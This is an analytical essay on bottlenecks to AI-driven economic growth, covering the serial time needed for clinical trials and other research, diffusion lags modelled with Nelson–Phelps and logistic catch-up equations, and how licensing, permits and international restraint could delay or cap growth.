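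## Which parts of research cannot be hurried?

Factories can multiply with technology that already exists, but growth that keeps accelerating also needs new discoveries. Some research needs a lot of serial time, meaning time that extra people or machines can't shorten. For example, if doctors want to know whether a drug causes harm after two years of use, someone has to take it for two years.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If nothing can shorten a share *q* of the time and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

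$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/k}$$

Take a ten-year drug programme that includes six years of clinical trials, so *q* is 0.6.

| Speed-up of everything except the trials | Length of the programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 6.4 years | 1.56 times |
| 100 times | 6.04 years | 1.66 times |
| Unlimited | 6 years | 1.67 times |

Going from a tenfold to an unlimited speed-up saves less than five months. Halving the length of the trials would save three years, so it matters a lot whether all six years of trials really have to happen in sequence.

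### Where the years go

Real trials take even longer. The median length of clinical development, which follows laboratory and animal work, was ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data on them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 years for 2024.

The trial lengths in the table are 2015 medians from a study of more than 17,000 trials, cited in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*. The success rates for the first two phases come from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the overall success rate comes from *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

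| Stage | Main question | Typical length | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | Part of the remaining 3.4 years | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 40 months | About 40% |
| Phase III and approval | Does it work in a large group? | 39 months, plus review | About 40% to 60% |
| All stages | | 10 years | About 10% |

The pass rate for phase III and approval follows from the other rates. The remaining 3.4 years cover phase I, the gaps between trials and the regulator's review. Cancer drugs do worse, averaging 10.8 years in trials and having less than a 5% chance of passing all three phases.

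### What the waiting is for

Some of the waiting is biological, because diseases take time to progress and side effects to appear, but this part can be short. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a trial of drugs for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. Testing one more drug takes about 37 months, but the main comparison follows each patient for only six months. If every patient could join on the first day and the preparation and analysis took no time, the result would come about six times as fast.

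Much of the rest is recruitment. The ALS trial needs about 160 suitable patients for each drug and recruits them at 54 sites. IQVIA's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025) describes recruitment as the largest opportunity to shorten trials. AI might find eligible patients sooner, but the small number of people with a rare disease would still limit recruitment.

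Administration adds further delay. IQVIA reports that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that academic researchers wait 12 to 18 months for a grant. Combining phases II and III into one trial, as the ALS trial does, takes 37 months, compared with the usual 6.7 years for separate trials. This cuts the time by more than half without any new biology, but regulators and companies have to agree to it.

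In other trials the biological wait is much longer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to noticeably more "interval cancers", which are cancers that a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next one. The researchers had to wait for these cancers to be diagnosed before they could count them.

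Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the last of them completed two years of follow-up in December 2024, according to AJMC. The results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months after the trial began. By then, the AI software that had read the scans was more than three years out of date.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. The result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, the trial would have needed roughly five times as many women to show a statistically significant reduction. A larger trial would have given a clearer answer, but the researchers would still have had to wait two years for it.

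Crop breeding has a similar problem. Suppose a wheat breeder needs five generations of plants and then three years of field trials. With one harvest a year, that takes eight years. If artificial light allowed four generations a year, the breeding would take only 15 months. But the field trials would still take three years if the breeder wanted to see the crop in three growing seasons. Planting in several regions would expose the crop to more kinds of weather each season, which might make one of those years unnecessary.

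### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei accepts that such limits exist but expects very fast progress anyway. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were smarter. These returns depend on what else the task needs. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The other limits he lists are slow experiments, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, human constraints such as law, and the laws of physics.

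He thinks the returns are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of its progress. Many of these are tools, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

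From this, Amodei guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments and equipment designs need several attempts, and each attempt takes time.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that a shortage of insight can delay a discovery for decades. But it is easier to see which clue mattered after someone has found the answer, and a list of famous successes leaves out ideas that looked just as promising but failed in experiments.

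Amodei's forecast also depends on much faster trials. He expects the whole process to take about a year for a drug that works very well, compared with ten years for trials now. His precedent is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators authorised after nine months. Trials of drugs with large effects can be smaller, because it takes fewer patients to detect a clear benefit. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast, so many people in the comparison groups soon caught it. Showing that a drug prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds could take decades, even if it worked just as well as the vaccines.

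### How much do slow steps limit research?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts Amodei's question into a model. (He is the co-author of Aghion and Charles Jones, whose model applied weak links to the whole economy.) Research consists of many tasks, and σ between them is below 1. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, and the others take up a share *u* of the research budget beforehand. Progress per dollar then speeds up by at most

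$$\left(\frac{1}{u}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones mostly sets σ at 0.5, which makes the exponent 2. He assumes that people account for two-thirds of research spending and machines, materials and buildings for the rest.

In his formula, a laboratory can move money to whatever is holding it back. If data analysis becomes free, the laboratory can spend the savings on more experiments. But it can't use the hours saved on analysis to make a two-year study finish sooner. The last column of the table therefore applies Amdahl's law, with *u* as a share of calendar time instead of the budget.

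| What AI does infinitely well | *u* | Jones's limit, per dollar | Amdahl's limit, in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times | 15 times |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. On Jones's figures, research can't speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. Once AI does 80% of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now for the same speedup.

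The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from research teams. Jones and a colleague estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of fields, and the median was about this value. Their estimate measures how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one, which may differ from how much a slow experiment holds back a fast computer. Jones's other argument is more persuasive. Computers already do regression calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly as much.

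### Could researchers avoid the wait?

Running more trials at once would produce more drugs. If each drug has a 10% chance of success and the chances are independent, testing 20 at once gives an 88% chance that at least one works. But drugs for the same disease often rely on the same theory of its cause, and if the theory is wrong, they all fail. The trials also compete for patients, and a successful drug still takes as long to test as it would have alone.

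Fewer trials would fail if the drugs entering them were better. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, almost 90% of drugs discovered with AI pass phase I, but only about 40% pass phase II, which is the same phase II rate as for other drugs. Using a different sample, IQVIA found that 75% of AI-supported programmes at smaller companies succeeded in phase I. Phase I mostly tests safety, and many of the AI drugs act on parts of the body that researchers already understood well. So far, then, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at finding out what causes a disease. If phase I success rose from 50% to 90% and nothing else changed, 18% of drugs would reach patients instead of 10%.

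Companies could also use AI to predict which trials will fail. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that would rank a drug that won approval above one that didn't about 80% of the time. But the results of earlier trials were among its most useful inputs, so it can't replace those trials.

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow measurement with a quicker one. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. But the quicker measurement can mislead. Early results from the Swedish screening trial showed that AI support found 29% more cancers, as Lund University reports, but the later count of interval cancers, a measure of missed cancers, fell by only 12%, if it fell at all. Perhaps some of the extra cancers would have stayed harmless until the next screening. Researchers must wait for the real outcome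 at least once before they know whether to trust the substitute. Ageing is the hardest case, and Amodei admits that scientists could double the human lifespan and not be able to tell for many years.

Simulation could save the most time, because it might replace some experiments. Researchers are building "digital twins", computer models of patients or organs, and growing small models of human organs in the laboratory. These methods have plenty of room to improve on animal studies. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that only a fifth led to human trials. Among 83 drugs whose later fate was known, three were clear successes for the condition first tested and four more succeeded with caveats. But these results also show how hard it is to predict what a drug will do in people. To do much better than animal studies,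 a simulation would need good human data, which take years to collect for diseases that progress slowly.

### What happens when research needs no experiments

Mathematics has almost no serial time of this kind. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. A few years ago, people mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, as djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Over a few months in 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

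According to AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, half of all notable conjectures used to remain open after about 100 years. At that pace, mathematicians would settle fewer than one in a hundred open problems in six months. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results OpenAI released on one day in October include proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

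This is a far larger acceleration than Amodei expects in biology, and it happened within a year. But it has had little economic effect so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually prove valuable if people came to understand them. Some uses, such as better software, could spread without much physical testing, but a new material or engine that relied on the mathematics would still need tests.

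Fields where research moves quickly could drive growth for a time, but if they remain a small part of the economy, slower parts will limit overall growth. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow steps hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. AI research faces more physical limits than mathematics because its experiments need computing power.

### When a delay becomes a limit

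A long wait doesn't necessarily reduce the long-run growth rate. Suppose companies start 30% more drug projects every year and each project takes ten years. The number of new drugs then also grows by 30% a year. But there are only about a fourteenth as many as there would be without the wait, because today's new drugs come from projects that began ten years ago, when the industry was that much smaller.

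Growth slows down if each project has to wait for the results of the one before. If each round of discoveries doubles what technology can do, technology improves by 7% a year with ten-year rounds and 15% a year with five-year rounds. To reach 30% a year with ten-year rounds, each round would have to multiply what technology can do by almost 14. More researchers can make a round more productive by trying more ideas at once, but they can't make it shorter than its slowest essential experiment.

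Such delays also rule out a mathematical singularity. If new ideas can speed up research or production only after a year of testing, growth this year depends on last year's ideas, which are finite in number. Growth could still get faster every year.

Amodei thinks that many important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives some support for this by describing inventions as new combinations of old ideas. When the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, and doctors later used the same algorithms in early screening for disease, without anyone having to discover anything new in between. There may be thousands of such combinations that AI could find and researchers could test at the same time.

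That would make the first round of discoveries very large. Later rounds would build on it, but work on a treatment that depends on how patients responded to an earlier one can't begin until those results exist. Amodei's compressed decade would have time for about ten rounds if trials took a year, as he hopes, but only one if they took as long as they do now.

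## Does slow adoption only delay faster growth, or cap it?

A discovery adds nothing to output until people use it. The diffusion lag is the time between when a technology becomes available and when people use it productively across the economy, and in the past it has often lasted decades. If AI spreads just as slowly, explosive growth might come later, or slow adoption might keep the economy from ever growing at 30% a year, however fast the technology improves.

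### Electric motors and computers

American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for driving machines at the turn of the century, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Electric motors didn't reach a similar share, 78%, until 1929.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, and all the shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings.

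David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain why factory owners were slow to switch to electricity. It didn't pay to scrap old factories that still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, TFP in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades below 1%. Electricity was only one cause of this growth. Wages also rose sharply when mass immigration ended, and firms began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Across the whole private economy, TFP rose by only 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

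In 2003, David and Wright saw early signs that computers would bring a surge in productivity, as electric power had. But Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that neither electricity nor computers seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy.

### Have the lags become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. They inferred the date from the shape of each country's usage curve, which is steepest soon after a technology arrives. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. This lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, a trend that began long before computers.

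Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including some recent ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
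| 4G phone networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies clearly spread faster than older ones, but solar power and electric cars didn't. Part of the trend toward faster adoption may also come from which technologies were included. One invented in 2009 can't yet have taken 40 years to arrive, and recent inventions that are spreading slowly may be missing from the data. For phone networks, Fink and colleagues measured how many people had coverage, not what they used it for.

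A technology can also arrive long before people make full use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they use them. AI software may reach almost every country within months and still take decades to change how most people work.

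### Two equations for catching up

Computers have improved by more than 30% a year, but the technology of a whole economy never has, so we need a model to see what slow adoption would do in that case. Let *T* be the level of the best technology available and *A* the level of the technology in use. In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that an economy adopts new technology faster when it is further behind. A simple version is

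$$\text{growth of } A = \varphi\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right)$$

where *φ* measures the speed of adoption. If *φ* is 10% a year, the economy closes a tenth of the gap between *A* and *T* each year.

Suppose frontier technology, *T*, grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously, and the technology in use, *A*, grows at a rate of *φ*(*T*/*A* − 1), with *φ* equal to 10% a year. *A* grows as fast as *T* once *T* is four times *A*. *T* takes about four years and seven months to grow fourfold, so the economy ends up that far behind the frontier, and slow adoption only delays the faster growth.

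Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare this with a "logistic" form:

$$\text{growth of } A = \varphi\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right)$$

When *A* is close to *T*, the two equations give almost the same growth. But *A*/*T* can't fall below zero, so growth in the logistic form can't exceed *φ*. If *φ* is 10%, the economy can't grow faster than 10% even if the frontier grows at 30%. In the long run, the economy then falls another eight months behind the frontier every year.

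The table starts with an economy that has adjusted to 2% growth at the frontier. In year 0, the frontier speeds up to 30%.

| Year | Growth of *A*, Nelson–Phelps | *A* as a share of *T* | Growth of *A*, logistic | *A* as a share of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 83% | 2% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 28% | 26% | 9% | 8% |
| 20 | 30% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The logistic form caps growth only if *φ* is below the frontier's growth rate. If *φ* were 40%, the economy would grow at 30% and stay at a quarter of the frontier's level, so slow adoption would again only delay faster growth.

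In Comin and Hobijn's model, every technology comes into use a fixed number of years after it is invented. With a ten-year lag and a frontier growing at 30% a year, the technology in use would be only a twentieth as good as the best available, but it would also improve at 30% a year.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two equations on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, letting education affect both adoption and each country's own innovation. The logistic form fit the data better. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. This is some evidence that a large gap doesn't automatically produce fast catch-up. However, these countries were adopting technology from a slow-moving frontier, and all of the adoption was done by people.

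The number of people who have adopted a single technology often follows an S-shaped curve, which is also called "logistic". That curve flattens when everyone who wants the technology has it. This doesn't imply a cap on growth as long as new technologies keep arriving, so S-curves for telephones or the internet are no evidence for Benhabib and Spiegel's equation. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of a technology isn't logistic once they count how intensively people use it.

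### Do the slow adopters matter?

Which of the two equations applies depends on whether the rest of the economy can do without its slowest adopters. Suppose each of many firms has a 10% chance every year of switching to the newest technology. Then *A* follows the Nelson–Phelps equation exactly if it is the ordinary average of the firms' technology levels, and the logistic equation exactly if it is their harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low values.

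An ordinary average is appropriate if the firms make the same product, because a few very productive firms can then supply most of what people buy. A harmonic mean is appropriate if each firm makes a different product and σ between the products is 0.5. If half the firms have a technology level of 100 and half have a level of 1, the ordinary average is 50.5 but the harmonic mean is about 2.

The same calculation works for other values of σ. If σ is 1 or more, slow adoption only delays growth. If σ is below 1 and each firm keeps the same share of workers and equipment, growth can't exceed *φ*σ/(1 − σ). Letting workers and equipment move to the slowest firms raises the limit to

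$$\frac{\varphi}{1-\sigma}$$

which has the same form as the growth formula in Aghion and colleagues' model of automation. With σ at 0.5, growth of 30% would then require *φ* to be at least 15%, so the average firm would have to switch to the newest technology about every seven years. Without that movement, it would have to switch about every three years.

Switching here means making full use of the best technology available, not just updating software, which some firms already do that often. American factories took more than four decades to make full use of electric motors. Slow adoption is therefore another version of the weak-link problem. It caps growth if the slow adopters make something essential that nobody else can supply.

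### A gain that comes only once

Both equations assume that the frontier keeps improving. If AI instead multiplied output by a fixed factor *G*, and adoption took *N* years, the gain would add ln(*G*)/*N* to the yearly growth rate over that period. Slower adoption would therefore add less to growth each year.

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.7 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
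| 10-fold | 23 points | 12 points | 5 points |
| 100-fold | 46 points | 23 points | 9 points |

The top row uses Jones's estimate of the gain from replacing all cognitive labour. Conversable Economist expects such gains to take a few decades, which would make them hard to notice in the growth figures. The bottom row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's example of automating 90% of tasks. Spread over 50 years, even this gain would leave growth far below 30%, though people would end up as rich as if it had come in ten years. Growth would be above average in the busiest years of adoption, as it was in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

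Firms might also never automate everything they could. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models rapid AI adoption with a ceiling on the share of automatable tasks that firms hand over to AI. If AI could do every task but firms always kept 5% for people, those tasks would be weak links, just as if AI couldn't do them.

### Why people might set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will be adopted slowly. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but took time. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a better model doesn't immediately change what a hospital or a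 factory does. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

In the future they describe, people spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI. This would limit the gain from better AI. By Amdahl's law, if checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it used to, AI can speed up that work at most tenfold.

Checking takes time partly because someone is liable if the work is wrong. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists liability and the cost of verification among the reasons firms don't automate every task that AI can do. Firms also depend on tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have never written down, such as which suppliers to trust. An AI system would have to learn this knowledge from people, who may be busy or may not want to train their replacement.

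In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than technical progress will. In the equations, *T* may grow very fast, but people determine *φ*. Moll and Imas similarly expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman.

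These are good reasons to expect a low *φ*, but they don't show that it must stay low. Narayanan and Kapoor described their 2025 essay as stating a worldview, and neither essay estimates how fast organisations can change. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove bottlenecks. They ask, for example, whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. If reforms like that succeeded in enough industries, the cap would rise.

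### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories around them, but AI might be able to connect itself to a firm's software, learn the work from old records and suggest a better way to organise it. The speed of adoption, *φ*, would then rise as AI improved. If *φ* started at 10% and rose by a tenth of its value each year, it would pass 30% in less than 12 years. Under the logistic equation, the economy could then grow as fast as the frontier, so slow adoption would have delayed faster growth rather than capped it.

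This requires AI to be good at long, poorly defined projects inside organisations it doesn't know, and tests of open-ended AI research suggest such projects are still difficult for it. Managers would also have to give it access to their records and the authority to change things. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who assume that superintelligent AI would remove such obstacles. Their criticism is fair, because AI could design a new workflow in minutes and still have to wait for a committee to approve it.

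Data on how firms use AI offer some support to both sides. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, measured the amount of text ChatGPT produced for OpenAI's business customers. That amount grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, so these firms accounted for about half of the total growth.

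Firms can therefore expand their use of AI very quickly after they adopt it. But generating more text doesn't necessarily raise economic output, and these firms had chosen to pay for the product, so they may not be typical. Among US public companies, adopters were larger and spent more on research than other firms. Employees mostly used ChatGPT for writing, communication and summarising information, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into the way they work. Firms seem to be adding AI to existing processes more than redesigning their work around it, much as early factories attached electric motors to their old drive shafts before new factories were designed around electricity.

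ChatGPT's early growth is even less informative. It reached 100 million users within two months, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters of the rapid view cite this as evidence that AI spreads unusually fast. Sceptics reply that signing up for an app is much easier than reorganising a company. The lack of a clear effect on national productivity so far doesn't settle the matter either, because it could result from slow adoption or from the early years of fast adoption.

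### Growth that doesn't wait for old firms

New firms can skip the reorganisation. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) reports that American startups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than other startups of the same age and industry, with fewer managers and entry-level workers, but similar valuations. Kim and Koning find that these firms do more with fewer people mainly by building AI into the products they sell, rather than by adding AI tools to existing jobs. Valuations reflect what investors expect, so they don't yet show that these startups produce more per worker.

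AI producers could also grow without waiting for most other firms to change. An AI company can use its own models as soon as they work. In Binder's calculations, the industries that make machinery, metals and energy matter most for fast physical growth, and they could sell much of their output to one another. A few thousand firms might be enough to start that growth.

The effect on total growth depends on the size of this fast-growing part of the economy. Suppose it starts at 5% of output and grows 30% a year while everything else grows 2%. If relative prices stay the same, it makes up half of the economy after 12 years, and total growth is then 16% and rising. If it starts at 1%, reaching half takes 19 years. In either case, slow firms delay fast growth but don't cap it.

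Prices probably wouldn't stay the same, though. As the fast-growing firms produced more, their goods would become cheaper compared with what the slow firms supplied. New firms would also have to enter the slow industries, and entry is hardest where the law or public ownership protects existing organisations, as in much of health care and education. If such industries accounted for a fifth of spending and never improved, and σ was 0.5, total output could rise no more than fivefold unless workers and equipment moved into them. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about six years.

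## Could law and politics hold growth down?

Laws already shield many slow organisations from faster rivals, and governments could also slow AI directly by limiting how companies train and improve it. Other rules reserve certain work for people, such as treating patients or arguing in court. Rules on planning permission, environmental assessment, energy and land govern what gets built, and most of them are older than AI.

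In Asterisk's debate, Clancy focuses on the older rules. American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and doctors, accountants, plumbers and hairdressers need licences. He expects governments to adapt these rules to AI, but slowly, because the changes have to go through democratic politics. He doesn't think any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks many of them together probably would.

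Regulation can prevent explosive growth only if enough governments are able and willing to restrain AI, and keep doing so for long enough.

### Are governments able to restrain AI?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI now looks easier to regulate than it did a decade ago. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that governments could probably enforce limits on the largest training runs for some time. Courts could also interpret copyright law so strictly that companies lost much of their training data. Governments could also exert control through ASML, which dominates the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment.

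Nuclear power shows that a large, visible technology can fall far short of its promise. It supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% now. According to the US Energy Information Administration, builders began work on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2009, expecting to spend $14 billion and finish in 2016 and 2017. The second reactor opened in 2024, and the total cost exceeded $30 billion. Regulation explains only part of the delay and extra cost, because the builders also started with an unfinished design and their main contractor went bankrupt.

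Unlike nuclear power, computing keeps getting cheaper. In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost about $105,000 ten years later. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a human brain learns with very little energy and data, so training costs could fall much further. Enforcing a ban would then take surveillance on a scale no government has attempted.

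This is a good argument against relying only on limits on training. But someone who secretly trained a capable model would still need data centres to run millions of copies, and factories and power stations to turn the copies' work into goods, all of which are hard to hide. A government that lost control of training could still enforce rules on use and building, at least within its own borders.

### How much growth would they give up?

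Rich countries have put up with costly restrictions for decades. California's housing department found in 2023 that housing projects in San Francisco took an average of 523 days to get planning approval and another 605 days to get building permits, or about three years in total. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated in 2019 that limits on housing had lowered US growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009, because workers couldn't afford to move to the most productive cities. The economist Brian Greaney later found errors in their calculation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

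Even the 36% figure is small compared with what AI might offer. If growth was 2% a year with the restrictions, it would have been about 3.1% without them. Voters who accepted losing one percentage point of growth might not accept losing 28. Much of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on this difference. They think the potential gains, which they put at several orders of magnitude, would give governments strong reasons to remove restrictions and companies strong reasons to get around them.

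But political support for a rule depends on who gains and loses from it, not just on its total economic effect. Limits on housing construction survive partly because they benefit existing homeowners, while many of the people who would have moved in can't vote in local elections. Similarly, if full automation made the economy much larger but cut most people's wages, a majority might vote to slow it unless they received a share of the gains.

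Besiroglu responds that workers might lose the power to insist. Once their labour was worth little and machines could suppress protests, the people who profited from AI could shape the rules. Clancy points out that this assumes AI is already very powerful. If other bottlenecks kept it weaker, the gains from deregulating and the political upheaval would be smaller.

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that institutions would have to change radically, because present ones couldn't support growth anywhere near 30% a year. In his view, people who expect growth to overcome regulation are implicitly forecasting large violations of property rights and a change of regime. That would be a reason to doubt that explosive growth would go smoothly in a democracy, but a weaker one in a country whose government can already clear land and approve factories by decree.

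### When does a rule cap growth?

A fixed wait for permits usually only delays growth, as a fixed trial length does when drug projects don't depend on one another. Waiting for a permit also costs less than equally slow construction, because developers don't have to buy steel and concrete until they have the permit.

Some laws limit the quantity that can be built. If a city approves at most 5,000 homes a year, having more robots to build them can't raise the number above 5,000. Height limits and protected land similarly cap total floor space. These rules can cap growth in one place, but they cap it everywhere only if builders can't build elsewhere.

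Use rules can also set a ceiling by turning work that machines could do into a weak link. About a fifth of American workers now hold a government licence for their job. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimate that less than 5% did in the early 1950s. The table extends the earlier calculation for the last 5% of tasks to larger shares of work, again assuming that people never get better at their part and everything else becomes free and unlimited. "Closed" means the number of people in the reserved jobs stays fixed, and "open" means all workers and equipment can move into them.

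| Share of work reserved for people | σ = 0.3, closed | σ = 0.3, open | σ = 0.5, closed | σ = 0.5, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 10 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |

If the law reserved a fifth of all work for humans and closed those jobs to newcomers, growth of 30% a year could last only two and a half to six years. Licensing often restricts entry, so the "closed" columns are relevant.

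But most licensing laws are less strict. They require a qualified person to take responsibility but don't forbid that person from using AI. If a lawyer with AI could handle ten times as many cases, and other licensed workers improved as much, every ceiling in the table would be ten times as high. A use rule is therefore most likely to hold growth down if it specifies how much work a person must do, for example by requiring a teacher for every 20 children.

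### Would enough countries hold out?

The European Union has restricted genetically modified crops for about three decades, and its farmers have grown almost none except one type of maize. This had little effect on countries that wanted the crops, and farmers outside the EU now plant about 200 million hectares of them. Europe also imports large quantities of modified soya to feed its animals, so the technology is still part of its food supply.

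Europe could keep resisting genetically modified crops because it gave up fairly little. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average. Nuclear power is a similar case. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. France didn't leave Germany behind economically, because coal, gas and later wind and solar could supply electricity too. Neither case shows what a country would do if a neighbour's output doubled every three years.

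Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than nuclear energy is, because AI could bring a decisive military advantage. If two countries started with equal output and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the faster one would have about ten times the output of the other after ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, and note that arms control hasn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

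Arms control did slow the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal, though. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But a similar record in restricting AI would not prevent explosive growth. The nine include the United States and China, and either economy is large enough to make global growth explosive if it grew fast enough.

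Smaller countries could do it too, but would need more time. Suppose one country grew by 30% a year while every other country agreed to restrain AI and grew by 3%.

| Permissive country's share of world output at the start | Years until it produces half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 20% | 6 |

A pact covering 99% of the world economy would thus hold down global growth for about two decades. In practice it might work for longer, because a country that starts with 1% of world output would have to grow almost 180-fold to reach half, and it would probably run out of land and domestic materials long before that. It would have to import chips, metals and energy from countries that had agreed to restrain AI, and they could refuse to sell.

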